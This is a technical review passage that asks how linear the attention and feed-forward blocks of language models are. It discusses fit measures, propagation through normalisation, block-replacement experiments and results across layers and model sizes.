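A random matrix (last row) is also about 0.5 from a scaled orthogonal matrix, so a distance of 0.5 is weak evidence of rotation.

*CAST* (Fu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) fitted matrices to full layers and measured the spread of their singular values as the largest minus the smallest, divided by the average. This is 0 for a scaled orthogonal matrix and about 2.4 for a large random matrix. GPT-2's layers scored between 2.7 and 21, so none was close to a scaled orthogonal matrix. However, the measure depends heavily on the largest singular value, which chance errors in poorly sampled directions can inflate.

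*On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* reports that diagonal matrices gave good approximations in DistilGPT-2, while the larger Pythia models benefited considerably from low-rank matrices that mix entries. Those fits predicted the output of a full layer including the residual connection, which favours diagonal matrices because the residual connection contributes an identity matrix, which is diagonal. Many of the matrices also covered only a small neighbourhood of similar vectors, so they don't show that a single diagonal matrix would work for a whole layer.

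The distance from a diagonal matrix also depends on the coordinate system, while the other two stay the same if we rotate the inputs and updates together. In a model with RMSNorm, the coordinate system is partly arbitrary, because normalisation commutes with rotation.

### Passing a matrix through normalisation

An orthogonal matrix Q leaves the length of every vector unchanged, so RMSNorm with equal gains divides x and Qx by the same number:

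$$N(Qx) = Q\,N(x).$$

*Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) gives this proof. *SliceGPT* (2024), a method for making models smaller, uses the property to rotate the residual stream without changing the model's output. LayerNorm allows only some rotations because subtracting the mean removes the component along the direction in which all entries are equal.

If a block's output were exactly sQx, where s is a positive number and Q is a rotation, we could delete the block by absorbing Q into the later weights and dividing the later updates by s to compensate for the stretching. A general matrix can't be absorbed this way because it changes the lengths of different vectors by different factors, and normalisation then divides them by different numbers.

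Karbevski and Mijoski (2026), in *W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need*, work out how large this effect is. They wanted to remove query matrices by changing the coordinates of the stream, which requires carrying a matrix M through normalisation. They look for a function f that changes the raw vector so that normalising it gives the same result as normalising first and applying M:

$$N(f(x)) = M\,N(x).$$

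If f is linear, a matrix after normalisation can be replaced with a matrix before it. With M = UΣVᵀ, the orthogonal factors pass through normalisation exactly. Writing y = Vᵀx, what remains is

$$f_\Sigma(y) = \frac{\Sigma y}{\sqrt{1 + \Delta(y)/(d\varepsilon)}}, \qquad \Delta(y) = \sum_k (1 - \sigma_k^2)\, y_k^2,$$

where ε is the stabilising constant. If every singular value is 1, Δ is zero and f is linear. Otherwise the denominator changes with y. A factor common to all the singular values is harmless if the following weights absorb it, so what matters is how much the singular values differ from each other.

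For RMSNorm in two dimensions with dε = 1 and Σ = diag(1, 0.5), the vector (1, 0) maps to itself, as it would under Σ. The vector (0, 1) has Δ = 0.75 and maps to (0, 0.38) instead of (0, 0.5). The vector (0, 10) has Δ = 75 and maps to (0, 0.57) instead of (0, 5), so making the input ten times as long makes the output only about 50% longer.

The derivation assumes that ε is positive, that normalisation has no offset, and that the learned gains have been separated out. Karbevski and Mijoski also assume that no singular value exceeds 1, which ensures that f exists for every input. The lemma before this analysis requires an invertible matrix. For LayerNorm, the formula applies to vectors whose entries average zero and to rotations that keep that average at zero.

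Karbevski and Mijoski show that for long vectors, f is nearly linear only if every $1 - \sigma_k^2$ is far smaller than dε/‖y‖². Fitted matrices are unlikely to meet this condition in practice. With d = 4,096, ε = 0.00001 and a vector of length 47, which is typical of ordinary tokens early in Llama 2 7B, dε/‖y‖² is about 0.00002.

Karbevski and Mijoski suggest informally that large random matrices might pass through normalisation almost linearly. But their argument is inconsistent. They correctly put the squared singular values between 0 and 4, which makes the largest singular value about 2, and then treat that value as only slightly above 1. Their result also requires ε to be much larger than $\lVert y \rVert^2 / d^{3/2}$. For the vector just described, this bound is about 0.008, and the usual ε is far smaller.

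### Fit quality and scalar distance together

The distance describes the fitted matrix, so its meaning depends on how well that matrix predicts the update.

| | Small scalar distance | Large scalar distance |
|---|---|---|
| **High R² for the update** | The block mainly lengthens or shortens each token's vector, depending on the sign of c. A scalar prediction should do almost as well. | The block applies a real linear transformation. The other two distances and the singular values help to describe it. |
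| **Low R² for the update** | The part that the token's own vector can predict is mostly a rescaling. The rest depends on other tokens or is nonlinear. | The matrix may be mostly noise, or may describe a small part of a complicated update. |

A worthless fit usually falls in the bottom right cell, since random matrices have a δ of almost 1. To test whether noise is responsible, one can fit two matrices, $W_1$ and $W_2$, to separate halves of the documents. In the formula for δ, $\mathrm{tr}(W_1^\top W_2)$ then replaces ‖W‖², and $\mathrm{tr}(W_1)\,\mathrm{tr}(W_2)$ replaces tr(W)². With these replacements, independent errors in the two fits cancel on average instead of adding to the norm. If $\mathrm{tr}(W_1^\top W_2)$ is close to zero, the two fits have almost nothing in common and δ has no useful interpretation.

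## Replace the block with its linear map and test the model

The replacement test swaps the block for the fitted map Wx + b and compares the model's predictions on new text with those of the intact model. This directly measures whether the model still predicts text well, which R², cosine similarity and scalar distance don't show because they only describe vectors inside the model. The result can differ greatly from what R² suggests, because later layers amplify some errors and are barely affected by others.

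### Small errors and large damage

Suppose the model's final vector has two entries, and its score for "yes" minus its score for "no" is ten times the first entry. For the vector (0.05, 3), this margin is 0.5, so "yes" is more probable. An error of (−0.1, 0) is about 3% as long as the vector, but it changes the margin to −0.5, making "no" more probable. An error of (0, 3) is thirty times as long as the first error but leaves the margin unchanged.

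More generally, let e be the error in a token's update, g the gradient of the model's loss with respect to that update, and H the matrix of second derivatives. For small errors, the loss changes by about

$$g \cdot e + \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^\top H e.$$

Least squares weights every direction of e equally, but g and H can be large in some directions and almost zero in others.

Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* that this mismatch has no limit. For any set of distinct texts with correct answers, they construct a transformer that answers all of them correctly. One of its layers turns its input vectors by an arbitrarily small angle, less than any other layer does, yet removing that layer makes every answer wrong. This happens because later layers amplify the small change, which the researchers call a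 snowball effect, while other layers make large changes in directions that don't affect the answer.

The theorem shows only that such a model can exist, but trained models have the same problem to a lesser degree. In the open model OLMo, layer 16 barely changes the direction of its input, yet removing it reduced accuracy by an average of 66% over ten datasets. Across the middle layers, the correlation between how much a layer changes its input's direction and the change in accuracy when that layer is removed was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. Ranking 28 layers by cosine similarity put a layer in the wrong place 93.8% of the time, compared with 96.4% for a random ranking. These results are for full layers, including the feed-forward network.

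Reconstructing the weights accurately doesn't guarantee low perplexity either. *Cross-Layer Subspace Coupling for LLM Compression* (2026) used several methods to reduce the attention output matrices of Pythia 1.4B to a quarter of their full rank. The method with the smallest reconstruction error had the second-worst perplexity among the methods that left the model coherent.

Damage can also build up when the model generates text. He, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* that pruning changed internal vectors and next-token scores little. But the final softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, amplified the differences, and these persisted from one generated token to the next. If a replacement changes the chosen token 1% of the time, independently at each step, a 200-token reply has a 13% chance of staying the same.

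### How to run the test

1. On held-out text, record the intact model's loss, its most probable next token at each position, and its scores on some tasks.
2. Replace the block in one layer with the fitted map. Keep the residual connection and everything else, and measure again.
3. Restore the block and repeat for each of the other layers.
4. Run the same tests with the update set to zero, which deletes the block, and with the update set to its training average.
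5. Replace several layers together, adding them in an order chosen beforehand.

The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so increasing the loss by 0.05 raises perplexity by about 5%.

Top-token agreement measures how often the changed model makes the same choice as the intact one, but it can exaggerate the damage. Suppose the intact model gives "big" a probability of 0.41 and "large" 0.40, and the changed model prefers "large". The two disagree, but hardly anything has changed. Yom Din and colleagues therefore also report surprisal, the −log of the probability that the intact model gives to the changed model's choice. In this example it is 0.92, compared with 0.89 for the intact model's own choice.

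Task scores need a correction for guessing. Hinostroza and colleagues measure the share of above-chance accuracy that a model loses:

$$1 - \frac{\max(\text{accuracy after} - \text{chance},\, 0)}{\text{accuracy before} - \text{chance}}.$$

On a test with four options per question, a drop from 65% to 35% means the model has lost three quarters of its accuracy above chance.

Deleting the block is the most important comparison. If the loss is 2.00 for the intact model, 2.40 without the block and 2.10 with the matrix, the matrix removes 75% of the increase caused by deletion. If deletion raises the loss only to 2.01, there is almost no increase to remove, and the test can't show whether the block is linear. Replacing the block with its average update is a useful second comparison because later layers may depend on a constant that the block adds to every token. In that case b alone would keep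 the loss low, and the result would not be due to W.

When we replace several layers, the later ones receive inputs that the earlier replacements have altered. We can keep the matrices from the intact model, or refit them in order from the first layer to the last, running the text through the partly modified model each time. If we refit a matrix to match what the real block computes from the altered inputs, it still describes the block. We can instead fit it to the intact model's update. The matrix can then correct earlier errors, which helps compression but makes it harder to interpret.

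### GPT-2 without later attention

Yom Din and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2023, on the 24-layer GPT-2. For each layer, they fitted a matrix that predicts the output of attention from the normalised vector $n_i$. They made separate fits for the feed-forward networks and for the normalisation steps. They then ran the intact model up to a chosen layer and, in every layer after it, replaced one kind of sub-module with its matrices. For attention, each later layer computed

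$$x_i' = x_i + A\,N(x_i), \qquad x_i'' = x_i' + \mathrm{FFN}\big(N(x_i')\big),$$

where A is that layer's fitted matrix.

This removes all mixing between tokens after the chosen layer, so the prediction at a token depends only on its own vector at that layer. The normalisation steps and feed-forward networks are unchanged, so the experiment doesn't test replacing the whole norm-attention block with a linear map.

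Linearising attention did the least harm, although attention is the only sub-module that uses other tokens. When the replacements started after about layer 7, all three kinds also predicted the model's output better than a single matrix that mapped the starting layer directly to the last. Yom Din and colleagues suggest that token representations often already contain the necessary context after the early layers. They also point out that the comparison may be uneven, because replacing feed-forward networks or normalisation leaves attention running on increasingly distorted vectors.

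Yom Din and colleagues didn't compare their attention matrices with deleting attention, so we can't tell how much the matrices contributed. *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) skipped attention in the top layers, and in some cases the models still did surprisingly well at naming capitals, answering questions about a passage and summarising news. But they fell to chance on arithmetic exercises. Yom Din and colleagues also tested single Wikipedia sentences, where there are few earlier tokens to attend to.

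### Neural Block Linearization

Erdogan and colleagues built a compression method, Neural Block Linearization, on the closed-form least-squares fit. It ranks the layers of a trained model, picks some of them and replaces their attention with fitted linear maps, without further training. All the maps are fitted to activations from the intact model. The paper's formulas use the previous layer's output as the input and don't include normalisation, so if they are read literally, each map replaces both the normalisation and the attention.

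The ranking uses the upper bound on the relative squared error mentioned earlier. To derive it, substitute the least-squares matrix into the mean squared error, which leaves

$$E\,\lVert Y - \hat Y \rVert^2 = \mathrm{tr}\big(C_{YY} - C_{YX}\, C_{XX}^{-1}\, C_{XY}\big),$$

where $C_{YY}$ is the covariance matrix of the updates and $C_{XY}$ is the transpose of $C_{YX}$. Next, rescale the inputs and the updates so that each has a variance of 1 in every direction. The cross-covariance matrix becomes

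$$K = C_{YY}^{-1/2}\, C_{YX}\, C_{XX}^{-1/2}.$$

Its singular values are the canonical correlations $\rho_i$. With $u_i$ for its left singular vectors, the error is

$$E\,\lVert Y - \hat Y \rVert^2 = \mathrm{tr}\big((I - KK^\top)\, C_{YY}\big) = \sum_i (1 - \rho_i^2)\; u_i^\top C_{YY}\, u_i.$$

The amounts $u_i^\top C_{YY} u_i$ are variances that add up to the total variance of the updates. Dividing by that total gives

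$$\text{relative squared error} = \sum_i w_i\,(1 - \rho_i^2), \qquad w_i = \frac{u_i^\top C_{YY}\, u_i}{\mathrm{tr}(C_{YY})}.$$

This is an exact formula, and the weights $w_i$ sum to one. Erdogan and colleagues replace every weight with 1, which gives their bound:

$$\text{relative squared error} \le \sum_i (1 - \rho_i^2).$$

This last step makes the bound very loose. The largest $1 - \rho_i^2$ would be a much tighter bound, because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term. Computing the exact error requires no more data than computing either bound.

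In the four-token least-squares example, the updates have variances of 1 and 5 and no covariance, so $C_{YY} = \mathrm{diag}(1, 5)$. The product $C_{YX} C_{XX}^{-1} C_{XY}$ is diag(1, 4), so $KK^\top = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0.8)$. The squared canonical correlations are therefore 1 and 0.8, and the bound is 0 + 0.2 = 0.2. The weights are 1/6 and 5/6, so the exact error is 5/6 × 0.2 ≈ 0.167, as before.

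### The residual connection in the bound

The paper's main text describes calculating the correlations between attention's input and its output, but the detailed pseudocode in the appendix first adds the input to the output, so the ranking includes the residual connection. The matrix and constant still come from the attention output alone.

This changes what the number means. In the four-token example, adding the inputs to the updates gives vectors with the covariance matrix

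$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 3 \\ 3 & 10 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the sum of $1 - \rho_i^2$ falls from 0.2 to 5/41 ≈ 0.122. It is still an upper bound on the relative error for the block's output, which is 1/15 ≈ 0.067. But it is below 0.167, the relative error for the update, so it no longer bounds the error of the map that the method actually inserts.

The residual connection also makes small updates look linear, as it does with R². Suppose the updates are noise unrelated to the input, with 1% of the stream's variance in each of 4,096 directions. Without the residual connection, every correlation is zero and the sum is 4,096. Adding the connection reduces each term to 1 − 1/1.01 ≈ 0.0099 and the sum to about 41. The ranking is therefore not a measure of linearity, though it may be acceptable for compression, since small updates are often safe to approximate.

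The paper's results also give little support to its claim that this criterion chooses layers more reliably than cosine distance. For Llama 3.1 8B, the scores on individual benchmarks are identical under the two criteria. With 16 layers replaced, the paper reports an average of 58.0 for cosine distance and 62.5 for canonical correlations, but the eight scores it lists for cosine distance also average 62.5. For Mistral 7B, the largest difference between the criteria is 0.6 points, and each average has a standard error of about 0.4.

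### Accuracy with the linear maps

Erdogan and colleagues tested four models on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reading and commonsense reasoning, each with a fixed set of possible answers. The table compares average accuracy after replacing attention with linear maps and after deleting it with He and colleagues' method. The 70B model's weights were rounded to 4 bits.

| Model | Attention layers changed | Intact | Attention deleted | Linear maps |
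|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 8 of 32 | 70.2 | 69.4 | 70.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 12 of 32 | 70.2 | 66.5 | 68.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 16 of 32 | 70.2 | 52.9 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 of 32 | 70.2 | 69.8 | 69.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 of 32 | 70.2 | 67.9 | 69.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 of 32 | 70.2 | 55.2 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 12 of 32 | 63.6 | 60.7 | 62.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16 of 32 | 63.6 | 50.2 | 56.8 |
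| Llama 3.1 70B | 32 of 80 | 76.0 | 75.7 | 76.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48 of 80 | 76.0 | 70.4 | 71.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54 of 80 | 76.0 | 48.3 | 65.4 |

With eight layers changed, the linear maps preserve almost all of the accuracy, but so does deletion. The maps clearly help only where deletion greatly reduces accuracy. They recover about half of the loss in Llama 3.1 8B with 16 layers changed, a third in Mistral 7B, and 62% in the 70B model with 54 layers changed. In Mistral 7B, the published rankings select the same layers for both methods, so the gain there should come from the maps rather than from a better choice of layers. Some of it could still come from the maps' constant terms alone, since the paper doesn't test replacing each block with its average update.

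The average scores don't show how sharply performance fell on MMLU. With the attention replaced in 12 layers, Mistral 7B scored 62.3, down from 65.3 for the intact model. Replacing the attention in four more layers, 16 to 19 (counting from 0), lowered the score to 33.0, and guessing would give 25. The model's score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell only from 80.9 to 76.4. In both Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the 16 layers the method selected were the second half of the network.

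The maps do less well on perplexity. When eight layers were changed in Mistral 7B or Llama 3.1 8B, the maps gave lower perplexity than deletion in three of four comparisons, provided they were fitted to the same kind of text used in the test. The improvement was largest for Mistral on Wikipedia, where perplexity was 5.59 with the maps and 6.81 with attention deleted from those layers. When the fitting and test texts came from different sources, the maps did worse than deletion in all four comparisons, including the one on Wikipedia described earlier.

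Replacing full layers lowered scores far more. Mistral 7B averaged 59.4 with eight full layers replaced and 56.2 with eight deleted. Fine-tuning the linear maps afterwards helped little. In the DeepSeek model, it raised the average from 62.4 to 62.5 with 12 layers replaced, and from 56.8 to 58.2 with 16.

Replacing attention layers with linear maps speeds up the model nearly as much as deleting them. With 12 attention layers replaced, Llama 3.1 8B processed a 2,048-token prompt 1.24 times as fast as the intact model and generated text 1.25 times as fast. Deleting the layers gave 1.27 and 1.29. The replaced layers don't need to store keys and values, which reduces the memory used for them by 37.5%. The method also works with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. For the DeepSeek model, the speed-up from speculative decoding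 rose from 3.23 to 4.07 with 12 layers replaced.

Erdogan and colleagues also tried replacing layers gradually, recalculating the ranking as they went. Mistral 7B averaged 63.6 with 12 layers replaced this way, compared with 68.3 when they chose all 12 at once. The gradual procedure also selected earlier layers, which are harder to linearise, so the lower score doesn't show that refitting is harmful.

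### Deleting attention outright

He et al. delete normalisation and attention together, so the residual stream passes straight to the second half of the layer. They choose the blocks by the cosine criterion described earlier and remove them all at once. Llama 3 8B averaged 67.6 over four benchmarks when intact, 67.4 without eight blocks, 65.8 without 12, 55.4 without 16 and 38.6 without 20. Llama 3 70B lost nothing without 32 of its 80 blocks and 1.8 points without 40. Removing feed-forward networks did much more damage. Mistral 7B averaged only 53.4 without eight of them, but lost almost nothing without eight attention blocks.

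*Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the expanded version of this work, gives three reasons why attention changes the stream so little: attention patterns are sparse, the tokens' vectors have become similar to one another, and the outputs of attention are small. None of these reasons requires the block to be linear. He, Sun and colleagues also found redundancy in models with random weights, which suggests that part of the similarity between input and output comes from the architecture rather than from training.

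*Hopscotch* (2025) reduces the damage from deleting attention blocks by learning which ones to skip and how to rescale the outputs of the remaining sub-modules. It skipped up to seven blocks in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, with an average performance drop of less than 3%. The rescaling also kept the internal vectors closer to those of the original model. Scalar corrections elsewhere in the model can therefore make up for some of what a skipped block contributed, without replacing the block with a matrix.

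### What survival shows

A model can survive the replacement because the matrix reproduces what the block computes, because the model barely depends on the block's output, or because the test doesn't depend on it. High predictability doesn't settle which of these is true. *Learning to Forget Attention* (2026) fits linear probes that predict attention's output from the token's own vector, and reports a redundancy score of 0.84 for GPT-2 and 0.92 for GPT-2 Medium, where 1 means that the probe predicts the output almost perfectly. It concludes that the attention is redundant because the information is already in the vector, but the model may still need the update. For example, if a block doubles an entry that would otherwise be too small to affect later layers, a matrix predicts the update perfectly, yet deleting the block would ruin the model's prediction.

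The opposite case is a block that is strongly nonlinear but makes no difference to the predictions. Deletion identifies it, provided we also delete blocks in combination. If two layers supply the same information, the model can do without either one but not without both. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on looking up the value for a given key. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect when they deleted any single layer after the first few. They infer that the early layers do the retrieval, but the result would be the same if later layers could replace one another.

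The scoring method can affect a benchmark result as much as the choice of which layer to remove. Song and colleagues removed layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and scored the models on MMLU in several ways. When they compared the probabilities of the answer choices, only the earliest layers seemed to matter. When the models had to write their answers, removing middle and deep layers also lowered scores substantially. Some of that drop may come from failing to produce an answer in the expected format, but a replacement that does well when scored on probabilities may still do badly when the model has to write its answers.

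Generation is more sensitive for reasons beyond accumulated errors. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 200 short problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer. Removing a single layer near the middle sharply reduced accuracy, even though the model had not yet generated any tokens in which errors could accumulate. They also removed a quarter of the layers and fine-tuned the model on the original model's answers. It recovered about 90% of its performance on tests with fixed answers, but only 63% on tasks that require writing.

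These studies removed full layers, so their losses could come from the feed-forward networks as well as from attention. There is very little evidence on how linearised attention affects written answers. Erdogan and colleagues show the replies of Llama 3 8B Instruct to one word problem about flowers in a garden. With 12 layers changed, the model reached the correct answer, 35, when attention was replaced by its linear map, but answered 26 when attention was deleted. With 16 layers changed, neither version produced a sensible solution.

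## Compare layers, model sizes and stages of training

An R² of 0.6 for one block is most informative when compared with the scores of other layers, larger models, or the same model earlier in training. No published study appears to report squared error, cosine similarity and scalar distance together for norm-attention blocks across layers and model sizes. Such a study would need only two passes over the text, one to fit the matrices and one to score them. For a 32-layer model with d = 4,096, the running sums for all layers would take about 8.6 gigabytes at 64-bit precision. Existing evidence comes from related measures, many of them applied to feed-forward networks or full layers, and these measures often show conflicting trends.

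### Making the scores comparable

All models in a comparison should process the same documents. Different models split text into tokens differently, so it helps to cut each document at the same character and sample the tokens that end the same words. Whipp tested how much the choice of text matters for feed-forward networks by fitting new matrices on Wikipedia articles, *Moby-Dick* and a book of mathematical puzzles. The ranking of layers hardly changed, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.99 between the profiles, but R² changed by 0.03 to 0.07 on average and by about 0.2 in the worst case. Layer rankings from different texts may therefore be comparable even when small differences in R² are not.

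Comparisons should also use relative squared error, which measures error relative to the size of the updates. The Alignment Forum post *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* reports that token vectors lengthen by about 4.5% per layer on average, which makes them about four times as long after 32 layers. If the updates grow at the same rate, the mean squared errors of equally good fits at the start and end of the model will differ by a factor of about 17.

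Using the same number of tokens for every model puts larger models at a disadvantage, because their matrices have more entries to estimate. The table gives the expected R² on new text, assuming that the inputs are independent and Gaussian and that the best possible matrix has an R² of 0.6 in every model.

| Vector length d | 12,000 training tokens | 20 training tokens per dimension |
|---|---|---|
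| 768 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 2,048 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 4,096 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| 8,192 | −0.26 | 0.58 |

With 12,000 tokens for every model, a researcher would conclude that larger models are less linear, although all of them are equally linear.

To compare models with different numbers of layers, we can plot the scores against relative depth, (ℓ − 1)/(L − 1) for layer ℓ of L, which runs from 0 to 1. But the first layer or two may have similar functions in models of any depth, so we can also plot the scores against layer number to see whether a pattern in the scores stays at a fixed layer or moves as models get deeper.

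Error bars should come from repeated samples of documents. Whipp's results for the eleventh feed-forward network of GPT-2 show why. Its R² was 0.67 in a survey of 15,000 tokens, 0.74 in a run of about 30,000, and 0.43 on average when Whipp tested on each fifth of the text in turn. The sampling formula predicts a difference of only about 0.01 between the first two, so the particular tokens in each sample must matter more than their number. When comparing two layers, it is best to use the same documents for both and take the difference within each sample, because an unusual document may affect both scores in the same way.

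### Depth

Whipp's survey covers every feed-forward network in three models with 12 layers and vectors of length 768. The table gives R² for the best affine map at each layer.

| Layer | GPT-2 | Pythia 160M | LLaMA-style 160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
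| 7 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 11 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 12 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The models show no common trend. GPT-2 and Pythia 160M use the same activation function, yet the ninth network is the least linear in GPT-2 and among the more linear in Pythia. Whipp concludes that each model learns its linearity, rather than getting it from its architecture. These profiles also conflict with Salfati's R² of about 0.95 throughout GPT-2, but that figure is for full layers, and Salfati's scoring method may inflate it. Either factor could hide a dip in linearity in the middle of the model.

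*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) instead describes middle feed-forward networks as near-linear, after fitting them by ridge regression on 10,000 tokens. It then replaces twelve of them one at a time, starting at the centre of the model, where replacement raises perplexity least, and fine-tunes the remaining layers after each step. However, R² doesn't reliably indicate how much a replacement will raise perplexity. In Whipp's LLaMA-style model, a matrix with an R² of 0.96 in the first layer raised perplexity by 76 points, from about 41. In GPT-2's first layer, a matrix with an R² of only 0.79 raised it by 2.6 points, from about 64. A middle network could therefore be hard to fit and still be replaced with little increase in perplexity. The two works also study different models, so the disagreement may be real.

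The most consistent finding for attention is that later blocks are easier to replace or delete than early ones. Erdogan and colleagues chose blocks from the second half of the network, using a ranking that partly reflects how small each block's update is. Other properties of attention don't follow this pattern. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* found that heads in some early layers of Llama 3.1 8B were easier to predict from other heads than those in deeper layers. The paper warns against generalising from this model and dataset, because the only consistent result was that predictability varied with depth.

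*From Self-Attention to Connection Laplacian* (2026) comes closer to measuring scalar distance. It scores how far the matrices that carry vectors between tokens are from a scaled isometry (a scaled orthogonal matrix).

| Model | First 20% of layers | Middle 60% | Last 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 124M | 0.152 | 0.096 | 0.284 |
| GPT-2 355M | 0.180 | 0.089 | 0.228 |
| GPT-2 774M | 0.102 | 0.066 | 0.206 |
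| GPT-2 1.5B | 0.089 | 0.065 | 0.112 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.114 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.066 | 0.067 | 0.094 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.079 | 0.057 | 0.053 |

In six of the seven models, the last layers deviate most. This is consistent with the finding that late blocks are easy to replace, because a block can apply a complicated matrix and still make only a small update. A matrix with a low score could be a rotation rather than a multiple of the identity. The scores also don't measure how well one fixed matrix would predict the updates.

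*Chaos in reason* (2026) measures the largest factor by which attention can amplify a small change in its input, taken over all the tokens in a sequence, and finds a factor above 1 at every layer. The output changes both because the attention weights change and because the old weights act on changed vectors. The paper attributes all the amplification that depends on the text to the change in weights, which is nonlinear.

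A factor above 1 isn't evidence of nonlinearity, though, because the linear map 2x has a factor of 2. The paper also finds that the factor grows roughly with the square root of the number of tokens, N, and links this to the nonlinear part. But the linear part can grow in the same way. Suppose every token attends only to the first one and copies its vector. Changing that vector by a length of 1 changes all N outputs by 1, so the combined change has length √N. Factors measured on texts of different lengths are therefore not comparable, and a linear map can still accurately fit a block with a high factor.

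### The near-linearity assumption in UniAttn

Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *UniAttn*, rely on near-linearity in the top layers of pre-normalisation models. UniAttn is a method for making attention faster by letting several layers share the same attention weights. The near-linearity is an assumption in their theoretical analysis, which they base on the finding of Razzhigaev and colleagues that layers are almost linear, together with earlier work on gradients during training. In the notation used here, with δ for a layer's whole contribution, they assume that

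$$x_{\text{out}} = x_{\text{in}} + \delta, \qquad \lVert \delta \rVert \ll \lVert x_{\text{in}} \rVert.$$

This condition includes the residual stream and restricts only the length of δ, the vector the layer adds. A layer that added a tiny, completely unpredictable vector would satisfy it. The claim about length is also debatable. If token vectors lengthen by 4.5% in a layer, δ must be at least 4.5% as long as the incoming vector, and about 30% as long if the two are perpendicular.

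Xiong and colleagues measured a different property, the similarity of attention weights between successive layers. They computed the cosine similarity for each text in four datasets and averaged the results. The averages were high in the top half of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and exceeded 0.9 in Llama 3.1 8B on a set of instructions and answers.

One dominant weight is enough to produce such a cosine. For example, the weights (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) have a cosine of 0.98, although the second and third tokens swap ranks. Weights that agree between layers can also differ greatly from one text to the next, and then no fixed matrix would reproduce their effect.

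UniAttn groups the layers in the top half of the model into sets of four. The lowest layer in each set computes attention weights, and the other three reuse them. Each of those three also adds a fitted matrix, applied to its input, to correct the error this reuse causes. On sequences of 5,120 tokens, the correction reduced the error to 2.9% of its original size in Llama 2 7B and 6.4% in Llama 3.1 8B.

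These percentages are weaker evidence of linearity than they appear, because the matrix predicts the error from sharing weights rather than the block's update. Xiong and colleagues also calculate the matrix from inputs and errors averaged over texts, which removes much of what makes individual tokens hard to predict. If the percentages are for those averages too, the error on a single text could be much larger.

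After fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B with UniAttn averaged 65.4 on three medical benchmarks, compared with 65.9 for ordinary fine-tuning. On two general benchmarks it scored 63.4, compared with 62.0. A version with some attention blocks deleted reached 65.0 and 63.2 after the same kind of training. Since the remaining weights can adapt, these scores are weak evidence of whether the original blocks were linear.

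### Model size

In the GPT-2 family, the matrices in the middle and last layers get steadily closer to scaled isometries as the models grow. Those in the first layers do too overall, except at 355 million parameters. Qwen 2.5's matrices also get closer from 3 to 7 billion parameters. Larger models have longer vectors and more heads, so measuring untrained models of each size in the same way would help to show how much of the trend comes from dimensions alone.

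Whipp's test on a larger model gave the opposite result. In TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters and vectors of length 2,048, the best affine maps for an early and a late feed-forward network had an R² of only 0.04 to 0.07, compared with 0.47 and 0.56 for the corresponding layers of the LLaMA-style 160M model. The median R² over TinyLlama's output entries was −0.02 in the early network and −0.21 in the late one. This suggests that the fit had too little data, since fitting a target of pure noise with 12,000 training tokens would also give −0.21.

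Still, sample size probably doesn't explain the whole drop. By the same formula, a network whose best possible R² was 0.6 would have scored about 0.52. The drop could be an artefact only if strong correlation between tokens made the effective sample far smaller. Whipp treats the result as a rough indication because the R² is small and a few high-variance entries account for much of it. Replacing either network with its matrix raised perplexity from 19.8 by 2.9 to 5.1 points, so a worse fit again didn't mean a large loss of performance.

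Larger models also tolerate more replacement. When Erdogan and colleagues replaced about 40% of the attention layers, Llama 3.1 70B lost less accuracy than the 8B model. But it also lost less when the layers were deleted, so the larger model seems to depend less on these blocks, whether or not they are more linear.

*Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests a possible reason. It compares models with nonlinear attention to models with linear attention and no other nonlinear parts. With nonlinear attention, the loss above its plateau fell in inverse proportion to the number of layers, regardless of how the variance in the data was spread over directions. With linear attention, this happened only when the variance followed a power law. Peng and colleagues explain that nonlinear attention can focus on the relevant tokens, so the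 model learns strong and weak directions in parallel instead of one after another.

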